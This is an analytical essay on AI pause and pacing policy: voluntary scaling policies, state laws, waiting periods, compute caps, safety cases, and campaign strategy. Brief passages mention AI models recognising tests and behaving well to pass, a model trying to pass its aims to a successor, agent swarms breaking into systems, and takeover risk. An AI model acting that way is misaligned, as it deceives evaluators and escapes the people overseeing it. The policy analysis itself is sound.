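The clearest answers came in September 2026, after Amodei called for slower progress. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said that China had no plans to slow down. But the head of China's security ministry warned that AI posed threats to the Communist Party, so the refusal did not reflect a belief that AI was harmless.

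In the United States, Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*, 2026). About two weeks later, he signed the White House accord and vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Trump had rejected restraint before he signed the accord, so the accord cannot explain why he rejected it, though a critic could say that it let him respond to public alarm without slowing anyone down.

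Critics can reply that a reassuring policy would succeed most if nobody in government ever considered a pause, and that official documents would show no trace of this success. The political scientist Matthew Crenson studied this kind of inaction in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago adopted a clean air law in 1949, while Gary, where a single steel company dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept people from raising the issue, even though it did little open lobbying. Researchers can't make such a clear comparison for AI, because every country with a leading developer was exposed to the companies' policies at about the same time.

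### Experiments on crowding out

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes reduce support for government regulation. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, the researchers varied what participants learned about these programmes and measured their support for regulation. Fairly modest programmes reduced support in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

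This is the best evidence that the mechanism critics describe is real, and because it includes officials, it is more relevant than a survey of the public alone. It also suggests that the spread of safety frameworks across the industry after Seoul would reassure people more than Anthropic's policy did by itself. But the participants were choosing between voluntary action and regulation, and a halt was not an option. A promise that satisfies someone worried about pollution may also not satisfy someone who fears that AI could kill everyone.

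Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019) studied a similar effect in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. Their weak measure was a "nudge" that enrols households in a green electricity plan unless they opt out. Their strong measure was a carbon tax, which would cut emissions much more but cost people money. In six experiments, one of them with people involved in policymaking, introducing the nudge reduced support for the tax. The researchers thought the nudge gave people false hope of solving the problem cheaply.

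The effect disappeared when the researchers disclosed how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly, and support for the nudge did not fall. This is encouraging for anyone who wants both company policies and stronger laws, and it favours the kind of warning that Campos wanted every policy to carry. Anthropic's admission in 2026 that it could not keep the risk low alone might work the same way, if legislators read it. However, the researchers could tell participants roughly what a green default achieves. Nobody can do that for a responsible scaling policy, because experts disagree about whether it greatly reduces the risk or hardly changes it.

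People can also become less supportive of laws when they feel that their own, weaker measures have made progress. Werfel (2017) ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan, where many households had cut their electricity use after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Participants he asked to report their energy savings became less likely to support a carbon tax, apparently because their own efforts made government action seem less necessary.

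All three studies measured opinions, and a change in opinion may not change the result of a vote. In a legislature of 100 members, losing ten supporters defeats a bill that had 55 votes, but a bill that had 20 would fail anyway. A pause in 2023 looked much more like the second bill. New York's legislature had passed the bar on unsafe releases, so a small change in the governor's willingness to accept it could have mattered a great deal.

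The experiments also don't track effects over several years. By acting voluntarily, companies might at first reduce support for regulation, but later make regulation easier by showing that the rules are workable. A survey taken on one day would detect only the first effect.

### Minimum or maximum?

Karnofsky expected companies' voluntary practices to become the minimum that lawmakers require, since a company cannot easily claim that a rule is impossible when its competitors follow it. Critics expect those practices to become the maximum, because companies can say that they are already doing what is reasonable.

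The state laws support Karnofsky on publication. Developers that had lagged behind must now publish a framework, and every large developer risks a fine for ignoring its own. New York then went slightly beyond California. It requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days.

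*The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, borrows much of California's definition of such an incident but widens it. California counts the theft of a model's weights, or the loss of control of a model, only if somebody is killed or injured. The federal bill omits that condition. So lawmakers do sometimes start from the companies' practice and strengthen it.

The record favours the critics on the question of stopping. California and New York both considered banning unreasonably dangerous releases, but both ultimately required companies to publish and follow frameworks they write themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) listed the ban first among the differences between the two states' bills, and New York removed it. Hubinger's plan required governments to turn conditions for scaling into law, but so far the American states have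 enacted only documentation requirements related to those conditions.

Congress may determine whether this minimum becomes a maximum. If it adopts California's rules and forbids states to go further, no state could restore the bar that New York dropped. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against using the California law this way. The group wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce safety standards, which would allow the minimum to rise. If Congress instead sets a national minimum that states can exceed, Karnofsky's account could still prove right.

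Competition with China and economic interest explain the absence of a pause better than the companies' policies do. Officials openly gave both reasons before and after the policies were introduced. Low public concern may explain part of the inaction in 2023, when most voters had only just heard of ChatGPT, but it explains much less in September 2026, when the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for slower progress. The policies probably helped weaken specific bills by giving legislators a milder alternative to copy, though the size of this effect is unknown.

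### Records that could settle the question

The most useful British documents would be the advice officials gave ministers between March and November 2023. If a draft from the spring listed a pause as an option and one from October dropped it because companies now had scaling policies, critics would have the direct evidence they lack. If officials dismissed a pause from the start as bad for growth, or never mentioned it, scaling policies did not displace a pause in British policy. Researchers can request these papers under freedom of information law, though officials may withhold policy advice. The government normally transfers its records to the National Archives after 20 years.

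In New York, the successive drafts of the RAISE amendments and companies' letters to Hochul's office would show who asked to remove the deployment bar and whether they cited their own safety frameworks. An interviewer should ask her staff what they would have proposed if California had not passed SB 53. They might say a veto, a vaguer bar or a narrower one, and each answer would imply something different about what the companies' policies changed. The interviewer should speak to the bill's sponsors separately from her staff, since each side has a reason to remember the negotiations in its own favour.

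A survey experiment could repeat the design of Malhotra and colleagues with legislative staff, asking about AI. One group would read about the companies' policies, a second would also read Anthropic's admission that it cannot keep the risk low alone, and a third would read about neither. All would then say whether they supported a duty to publish, a bar on unsafe releases and an immediate halt. Each measure needs its own question because the policies could raise support for the duty to publish while lowering it for the other two. Researchers could question the same staff again a year later to see whether any early loss of support lasted once the companies' practice had become law.

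## Should limits depend on safeguards, or hold regardless of them?

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the leading American AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. That year, "pacing" came to mean slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people eventually signed, and that OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. They thought the letter implied that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that having some way to slow it down would help.

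It also left open what a limit should look like. In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing meant, so opponents could misrepresent what supporters wanted, and supporters could promise benefits that would never arrive.

Most proposals use one of two kinds of limit. The first blocks a model above a threshold until the developer has safeguards or a convincing safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The second applies regardless of the developer's safeguards or safety case. It may cap the computing power a company uses for AI research, make the company wait before using a new model to help build the next one, or stop development altogether.

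### What Amodei and OpenAI proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons in September for slowing down. AI was speeding up its own development, and he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like those that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. In 2023 he had wondered what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause, but he now thought that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Altman's view was similar. Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) quotes him naming safety cases and monitoring as the measures that would slow progress.

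The September essay also considered limits that would hold regardless of safeguards. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, Amodei described four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. One was a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he modeled on the Cold War agreements capping American and Soviet missiles.

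On 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. In the same essay he proposed a law with two kinds of limit. Governments could block the training or release of models that reached certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, however well it had done in its safety tests. An agency could make the wait much longer.

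Anthropic's own steps were more modest. The six-week delay to its next model applies to pretraining, the first stage of training, and Amodei said the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait.

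That blog pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original training date, and that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. The blog took the filing as a sign that the delay was real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The evaluators Anthropic has since let in could probably check both measures if they can see its training records.

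On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They announced no new delay, but cited the company's September pause and its decision to publish sensitive figures on its progress. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that OpenAI wanted an agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wanted a law. OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the limit.

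### Who decides that a model is safe enough?

A limit that depends on safeguards requires two judgements: whether a model has crossed the line, and whether its safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI proposed using perplexity, alongside other tests, as a safety metric. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, and a lower score means better prediction. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent (e^−0.99). OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at 0.76, or 47 per cent. The company expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, or about 50 per cent.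 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI does not know what these abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

Pachocki acknowledged that companies use different data, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare, and that models can become more capable by reasoning for longer, with no change in perplexity. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would therefore have missed most of the company's progress in those years.

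The second judgement is harder. Westover (2026) objected to pacing AI development by safety cases in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Under this system, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development until it has answered their concerns.

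His first objection was that a rule about releasing models misses other dangers. A thief could steal a company's new training methods even if the company never used them to build a dangerous model. The rule may also take effect too late. Westover compared it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. That is a bad plan even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, because the brakes may be weaker than expected.

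Westover's second objection was that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expected companies to go on taking dangerous risks, "but now with a stamp of approval". He also thought it would be hard to write a standard or law for such arguments.

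This is the criticism that safety policies legitimize scaling, applied to a stricter system than any company's policy, in which outside auditors can refuse approval. The criticism is a prediction, since nobody has tried the system yet.

*AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety* uses a target of 0.25 per cent for existential risk. If an auditor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is dangerous and must get that down to 0.25 per cent, the odds of danger have to fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 399. A convincing safety case would therefore need evidence about 100 times as likely to come from a safe model as from a dangerous one. If a dangerous model can recognise a test and behave well, it is about as likely as a safe model to produce good results, and the auditor learns almost nothing from them.

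GPT-6 Astra's testers could not tell whether it was safe, as Rodriguez (2026) notes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. A rule that required outsiders to be convinced that a model is safe might have kept it off the market. OpenAI now wants the first common threshold to depend on how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't set the limit that would determine whether a model like Astra passes.

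Mowshowitz had similar doubts about Amodei's proposals. He liked compulsory risk reports but did not see how to write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. The major companies already test their models, and he wanted Anthropic to explain how the results would have consequences. He also thought companies had not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

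### Limits that need no safety case

The alternatives replace the question of whether a model is safe with questions that an auditor can answer more easily.

| Limit | What someone has to judge | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case at a threshold | Whether a model has crossed the line and whether the developer's argument is convincing | Auditors accept a weak argument, or the rule acts too late |
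| Waiting period | Whether a model is significantly more capable, and what staff use it for | Staff describe capability research as safety work, or the wait is too short to matter |
| Cap on computing power for research | How much computing power goes to each use | Companies obtain training data from customers, or learn to do more with less |
| Full pause | Whether anyone is still improving frontier models | Developers outside the agreement continue, or progress jumps when the pause ends |

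A waiting period sets a company back by the extra work it could have done with its new model. Suppose the new model lets researchers work 25 per cent faster than the old one. In a 75-day wait, they do work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so they lose 15 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 37.5 days. With a 14-day wait, they lose about 3 days in the first case and 7 in the second.

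In August the AI Futures Project suggested letting companies use only models at least nine months old for research. This rule has the most effect when AI is accelerating AI research, which is the situation its supporters fear. The project noted that people who doubt such an acceleration might accept the rule because they would expect it to have little effect. Karnofsky had made the same argument for if-then commitments. But unlike those commitments, a waiting period avoids later arguments about whether a test result was alarming.

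AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which contains the nine-month proposal, also describes a rule for computing power. Companies might have to use 70 per cent of it to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and publish the results and most of the code from that research. Auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used the 25 per cent to improve its models would bear the whole cost and give the benefit to its competitors. Hubinger, who had defended conditional pauses in 2023, inspired this part of the plan.

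In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) simplified the idea to a cap of 15 per cent on the share of a company's computing power used for capability research, with auditors verifying each company's disclosures. The example company in the paper uses 64 per cent for such research, so the cap would cut its research computing by more than three quarters. But a percentage cap allows more research computing as a company's total computing power grows. If that total doubled every six months, research computing would return to its original level in about a year, although it would still be far lower than without the cap.

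A full pause is the simplest rule to check. The August plan would make companies use all their computing power to serve customers and none for training. Staff could still find more efficient ways to run existing models, and companies might stockpile data.

### How much time would each limit buy?

On 1 December, the AI Futures Project responded to Amodei's second essay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the waiting period but estimated that 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland estimated that the six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous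 capabilities by two to three days, because Anthropic's research would continue during it.

These figures are very uncertain. Lifland described those for the 60 to 90 day period as medians of wide distributions. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He thought the figure for the pretraining delay was slightly too low. The forecasts behind the model also vary. In August, members of the group gave median dates from 2027 to 2030 for the full automation of coding. The group wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, and independent modellers have not confirmed its numbers. Still, the ranking is plausible, because a rule that slows research all the time should delay progress more than a single late start.

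Larsen and Dean estimated that their cap would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid progress driven by AI research, by about a year. They thought even this delay was probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and wanted governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

Lifland wanted the United States to pause AI research first, partly to show China it was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. One model for that slowdown is the group's own Plan A, which would pause frontier development for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. The other is MIRI's Plan S, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes as a coalition led by the United States and China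 that would limit the computation used in training, track AI chips and ban dangerous research. The paper says this would be technically sufficient if governments acted immediately, but that advances in AI would weaken it. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

### What unconditional limits hold back

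A limit that ignores safeguards also slows developers who have good ones. The AI Futures Project itself made this argument in August, when it said its best guess at the ideal system was a maximum level of risk enforced by outside assessors. A constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is more useful later, when the danger is greater and more capable AI can help with safety research. A cap also gives a company no reason to choose a safer but more expensive method. And if staff catch a model trying to give its successor its own aims, they need to withdraw that model, which a rule about computing power does not require.

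By late November, Westover was arguing that safety cases were the wrong approach "right now". This was only a partial reversal, because the August plan had already warned that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and that a poor version could crowd out rules that are harder to game. The plan also illustrated how much danger a conditional rule might permit, using a limit of 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month for each of three companies. At that rate, the combined risk reaches 40 per cent after about 17 months.

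A full pause is also hard to time. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof argued that nobody can know in advance when extra time will be most useful, and that pausing too early also stops people from learning when that moment will come. felipecalerof preferred caps that rise at an adjustable rate. Leicht called it a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position.

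The AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but thought China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models. In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly put China six to seven months behind, or 13 to 14 if it could no longer follow the United States closely. It concluded that limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

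These estimates weaken the objection to a short, fixed limit more than the objection to a long pause. They also create a problem for safety cases, because the delay they impose has no fixed length. A company that cannot convince its auditors might wait two months or five years, and a government worried about China would be tempted to press the auditors to hurry.

Uniform limits have an advantage when people distrust the government. The August plan pointed out that a cap applies equally to every frontier company, whereas officials could use a judgement about safety to punish a company they disliked. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, shared the fear of misuse but wanted narrower rules that would target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and would avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. The Institute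 for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, combines the two kinds of limit. A threshold triggers the rule, and companies then get incentives to move computing power and staff away from the riskiest research.

### A conditional pause, or a concession?

Amodei's proposed power to block models would write the conditional pause of 2023 into law. Like Hubinger's plan, it postpones the hardest question, what counts as safe enough, in this case by leaving it to a regulator. Lifland supported Amodei's proposal despite the "many huge problems" he saw, because he trusted companies even less to weigh the risks to the public.

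The waiting period goes further toward meeting the critics' concerns. It treats fast development as dangerous in itself, so even a company that has passed every test must slow down. Anthropic's first policy had no such rule. However, the wait ends on a fixed date unless an agency extends it, and the company may then continue without having shown that doing so is safe. Pause campaigners want the wait to last until the company has shown this.

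Lifland's own limit is also partly conditional. Lifland wanted to prevent the most dangerous systems only until people know "with high confidence" how to build them safely, which is the kind of condition for resuming that Hubinger had asked campaigners for. Companies would wait under Lifland's plan while researchers looked for a safe method, whereas Amodei's plan would have companies continue building at a slower pace and study the models they built.

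Amodei also promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of how the company would discover this, or why he should expect it to stop. He also wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show whether Amodei objects only to pausing unilaterally, in which case he and the campaigners could work on the same treaty, or whether they disagree about anyone stopping.

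## Should someone who wants a halt oppose these policies or support them on conditions?

Some campaigners for a halt oppose responsible scaling policies because they see them as permission to keep scaling. Others support the policies while calling them insufficient, or will support them only if companies make certain changes. Campaigners can also press for thresholds so strict that no developer could pass them.

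### What the campaigning organisations do

The organisations that want a halt mostly address their demands to governments. MIRI said in 2024 that it aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. ControlAI, which used a truck to mock "responsible scaling" in 2023, published a plan in 2024 to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. According to the online reference site Longterm Wiki, PauseAI wants an international agreement, controls on the chips needed for training, and a ban on training runs above a set amount of computing power. It has no documented policy successes.

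PauseAI has nevertheless used the companies' promises to criticize them. In August 2025 it published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and it did not withdraw the model. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. In July 2025, no company received more than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

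These cases support one step in the defenders' argument, that published promises give outsiders a standard to hold companies to. They also show that an organisation can hold a company to a policy without endorsing it.

Lifland came closer to endorsement in December 2026, calling Amodei's proposals a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. Amodei thought the right choices could make the risk very small, but Lifland thought reducing it that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement.

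### The choice in numbers

Some invented numbers show what the choice depends on. Suppose that without the policies there is a 10 per cent chance of a pause, and that the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent with a pause and 20 per cent without one. The overall risk is then 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 20, or 18.2 per cent.

If a policy cuts the risk without a pause from 20 to 16 per cent, someone who wants a halt should support it even if it makes a pause impossible, because 16 per cent is lower than the overall risk of 18.2 per cent without the policy. If the policy cuts the risk only to 19 per cent, the answer depends on how likely a pause still is under the policy. If that chance is *q*, the overall risk is 19 − 17*q* per cent, which is higher than 18.2 per cent when *q* is below about 4.7 per cent.

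| Risk without a pause, once the policy exists | Overall risk if a pause becomes impossible | If its chance falls to 2% | If its chance stays at 10% | If its chance rises to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 16.0% | 15.7% | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| 18% | 18.0% | 17.7% | 16.4% | 14.8% |
| 19% | 19.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% | 15.6% |
| 20% (no protection) | 20.0% | 19.6% | 18.2% | 16.4% |

A policy that eliminates any chance of a pause must cut the risk by 9 per cent, from 20 to 18.2 per cent, to break even. The required cut is close to the 10 per cent chance of a pause that the policy eliminates, and the two figures would be equal if a pause removed all the danger. Someone who puts the chance of a pause at 40 per cent would need the policy to cut the risk by 36 per cent.

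The size of the danger has little effect on whether a policy is worth supporting. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano, whose thinking lay behind the first policies, puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50 per cent if people build AI as fast as they can. Replacing the 20 per cent in the example with 50 raises the cut needed from 9 to only 9.6 per cent. A pessimist and an optimist about AI should therefore agree on whether to support a policy, provided that they agree on the proportion of the risk it removes and on how much it lowers the chance of a pause, and have similar views of how safe a pause would be. With the example's original 20 per cent, a risk under a pause of 10 per cent instead of 2 would lower the cut needed to 5 per cent.

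The 2023 disagreement between Christiano and the campaigners fits this account. He hoped that internationally enforced rules would cut the risk tenfold. In the example, that would lower it to 2 per cent, the same level as a pause, so giving up the pause would not increase the risk. Nobody has a good estimate of how much the existing voluntary policies reduce risk. Campaigners who believe these policies do almost nothing should oppose them if they make a pause even slightly less likely.

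The example also assumes that a campaigner can accept or refuse the policy, but by December 2026 the policies existed and two American states had made publishing them a legal duty. One organisation's opposition would not remove them or the protection they give, but it could change how much other people rely on them. In the carbon tax experiments, support for the stronger measure stopped falling once people learned how little the weak one would achieve. If AI policies work the same way, a campaigner who publicises their limits could keep the protection without much reducing the chance of a pause.

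### Which conditions are worth asking for?

A good condition preserves a policy's protection while making a halt more likely, or at least no less likely. Campos wanted a declared risk tolerance and a warning that the policies were not a model for law. Campos also wanted each policy to point to a second document of rules that its authors believed would be sufficient and that governments should enact. Anthropic did part of this in February 2026, when it published recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans.

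Other campaigners want each company to promise to stop if the others do. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office to demand such a promise from its chief executive. The promise requires nothing of a company until its competitors stop, so it looks easier to obtain than a pause by one company. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disagreed. A company that makes the promise must later decide from ambiguous evidence whether its competitors have really stopped, and he thought companies tend not to act on such evidence. An inspector the companies agree on could make the evidence clearer, which is a reason to ask for inspection along with the promise.

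Campaigners for a halt could support a policy's security conditions even if they reject the rest of it. According to Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants developers to pause progress on frontier algorithms until their security and alignment work is ready. He fears that if a company built a very powerful system and then held it back, somebody would steal it or the techniques behind it. A halt is much less useful if that happens, so better security would make a halt more effective and continued development safer.

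Conditions on a policy's text are not enough if the company is also lobbying for a law that would make a halt harder. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a leaked draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and took it to a single court in Washington. The government would have to show an imminent risk and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. The draft would also stop states from halting a model over an imminent catastrophic risk.

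Amodei later took a softer public position. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presented his proposals as a minimum and opposed a broad federal override of state laws. But a campaigner who had backed Anthropic's policy hoping to turn it into law would have good reason to compare the two texts.

In an appeal to Anthropic's staff, Mikhail Samin alleges that the company lobbied against making responsible scaling policies mandatory (*Mikhail Samin's Shortform*). Anthropic did publicly endorse California's SB 53 in 2025, though that law lets each developer write its own framework. People who support the policies on conditions could ask companies to publish the draft laws and comments they send to officials, which would settle disputes like this one.

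### Thresholds that amount to a stop

The usual objection to Hubinger's idea of impossible thresholds is that the resulting halt might never end. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that nobody can strictly prove a new AI system safe, because it might hide its intentions even under close examination. A moratorium that required proof would therefore continue by default, and people who feared for their jobs might also fight to keep it.

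In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thought there was little risk of a halt lasting extremely long. She compared people who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. In her view, the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little.

Strict conditions have ended an industry before. Switzerland never banned fur farming, but it requires farmers to keep the animals much as a zoo would, and the country has no fur farms. Germany tightened its rules in 2017, and its last fur farm closed two years later. However, fur farming was a tiny business in both countries, and the government set the rules. AI companies write their own scaling policies and can weaken them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. A condition that companies cannot meet is therefore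 likely to last only if it is law.

Some researchers would avoid thresholds. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of the more than two dozen academics who in October 2026 proposed a pause of about ten years, built into the hardware. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. The plan depends on the few companies that dominate the chip supply chain, so governments would not need to judge any model's safety, but they would still have to order the change.

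### Do radical demands help moderate ones?

The more extreme part of a movement, which sociologists call its radical flank, might make moderates look reasonable or discredit everyone who shares the cause. Haines (1984), in *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights*, found that moderate American civil rights groups received more outside money in the 1960s as other groups became more militant. Much else changed in those years, so militancy may not have caused the increase.

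In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran experiments in which 2,772 people read about imaginary groups in the animal rights and climate movements. Support for a moderate group rose when people also read about a group that used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but not when the other group pursued a radical goal by ordinary means.

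A study of a real campaign found a similar result. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024) surveyed the same 1,415 people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil blocked London's orbital motorway in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The study had no comparison group of people who hadn't heard about the protest, and supporting an organisation is different from supporting a law.

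The research is less encouraging for pause campaigners than it seems. Most of them pursue a radical goal with lawful tactics, a combination that did not help moderates in the experiments. Tactics extreme enough to help moderates might reduce support for the campaigners themselves, an effect that Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) found for several causes in *The Activist's Dilemma*.

The demand for a halt could have made METR's policies look more sensible, the reverse of what campaigners wanted, because METR had presented them as a middle ground. Campaigners can reduce this danger by offering a different middle option. ControlAI's request for binding rules could be one, since it asks for more than company policies but less than a worldwide halt.

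### Abolition and larger cages

Animal advocates have had almost the same argument for decades. The law professor Gary Francione argued in *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) that reforms such as larger cages make people more comfortable with using animals and so help the practice continue. Reformers answer that abolition is a long way off and billions of animals are suffering in the meantime.

A reform that lets an industry continue on conditions can still shrink it by raising its costs. From 2015 California required farmers to give hens more space. Mullally and Lusk (2018) estimated in *The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions* that by July 2016 the state had about 35 per cent fewer laying hens than it would have had without the rules. The decline came from higher costs, so it doesn't show whether Californians became more or less willing to abolish egg farming. Safeguards for AI have costs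 too, but so far these have been small compared with the money that companies are raising.

A partial ban on hen cages in Europe did not end the demand for a full one. The European Union outlawed the barest cages from 2012 but allowed larger ones. Campaigners then collected about 1.4 million signatures against all cages, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to propose a phase-out by the end of 2023, but it missed that deadline. Both sides can cite this case, reformers for the signatures and Francione's supporters for the delay.

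In *Moderate Versus Radical NGOs* (Espinosa and Treich, 2021), participants read either a case for treating animals better and eating less meat or a case for ending all use of animals. Both texts weakened people's justifications for eating meat, but neither made people more willing to donate, sign petitions or subscribe to a newsletter on plant-based food. The abolitionist text may have made them less willing, apparently because they resented the pressure. The experiment measured only immediate reactions to one text.

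Among the public, this resentment is probably a smaller problem for a campaign to halt AI, because a halt on new models would not take away the ones people already use. It could be a larger problem among the companies' employees, whose work the campaigners condemn.

### Stopping alone

Employees faced a similar choice in autumn 2026. After Coxon's departure in September, more people in the industry began to resign or speak publicly. In *AI #189*, Mowshowitz mentions David Robinson's resignation, a day of testimony in New York and OpenAI's firing of three safety employees. Wiblin thought staff pressure had achieved a remarkable amount for little effort, partly because companies fear losing the people they need.

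The blogger Scott Alexander objected to one form of this pressure in his essay *Against SURA*. SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is his name for the view that companies worried about AI must stop regardless of what their competitors do, that worried employees should quit even if they do safety research, and that a worried country should restrict AI even if others race ahead.

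Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He expects the first to fail, so he wants to preserve the second as a fallback. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) summarises the fallback in *Contra Scott on SURA*, careful companies build up a lead, stop together just before AI becomes seriously dangerous, and use the lead to make one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. If careful people leave these companies now, they weaken the fallback.

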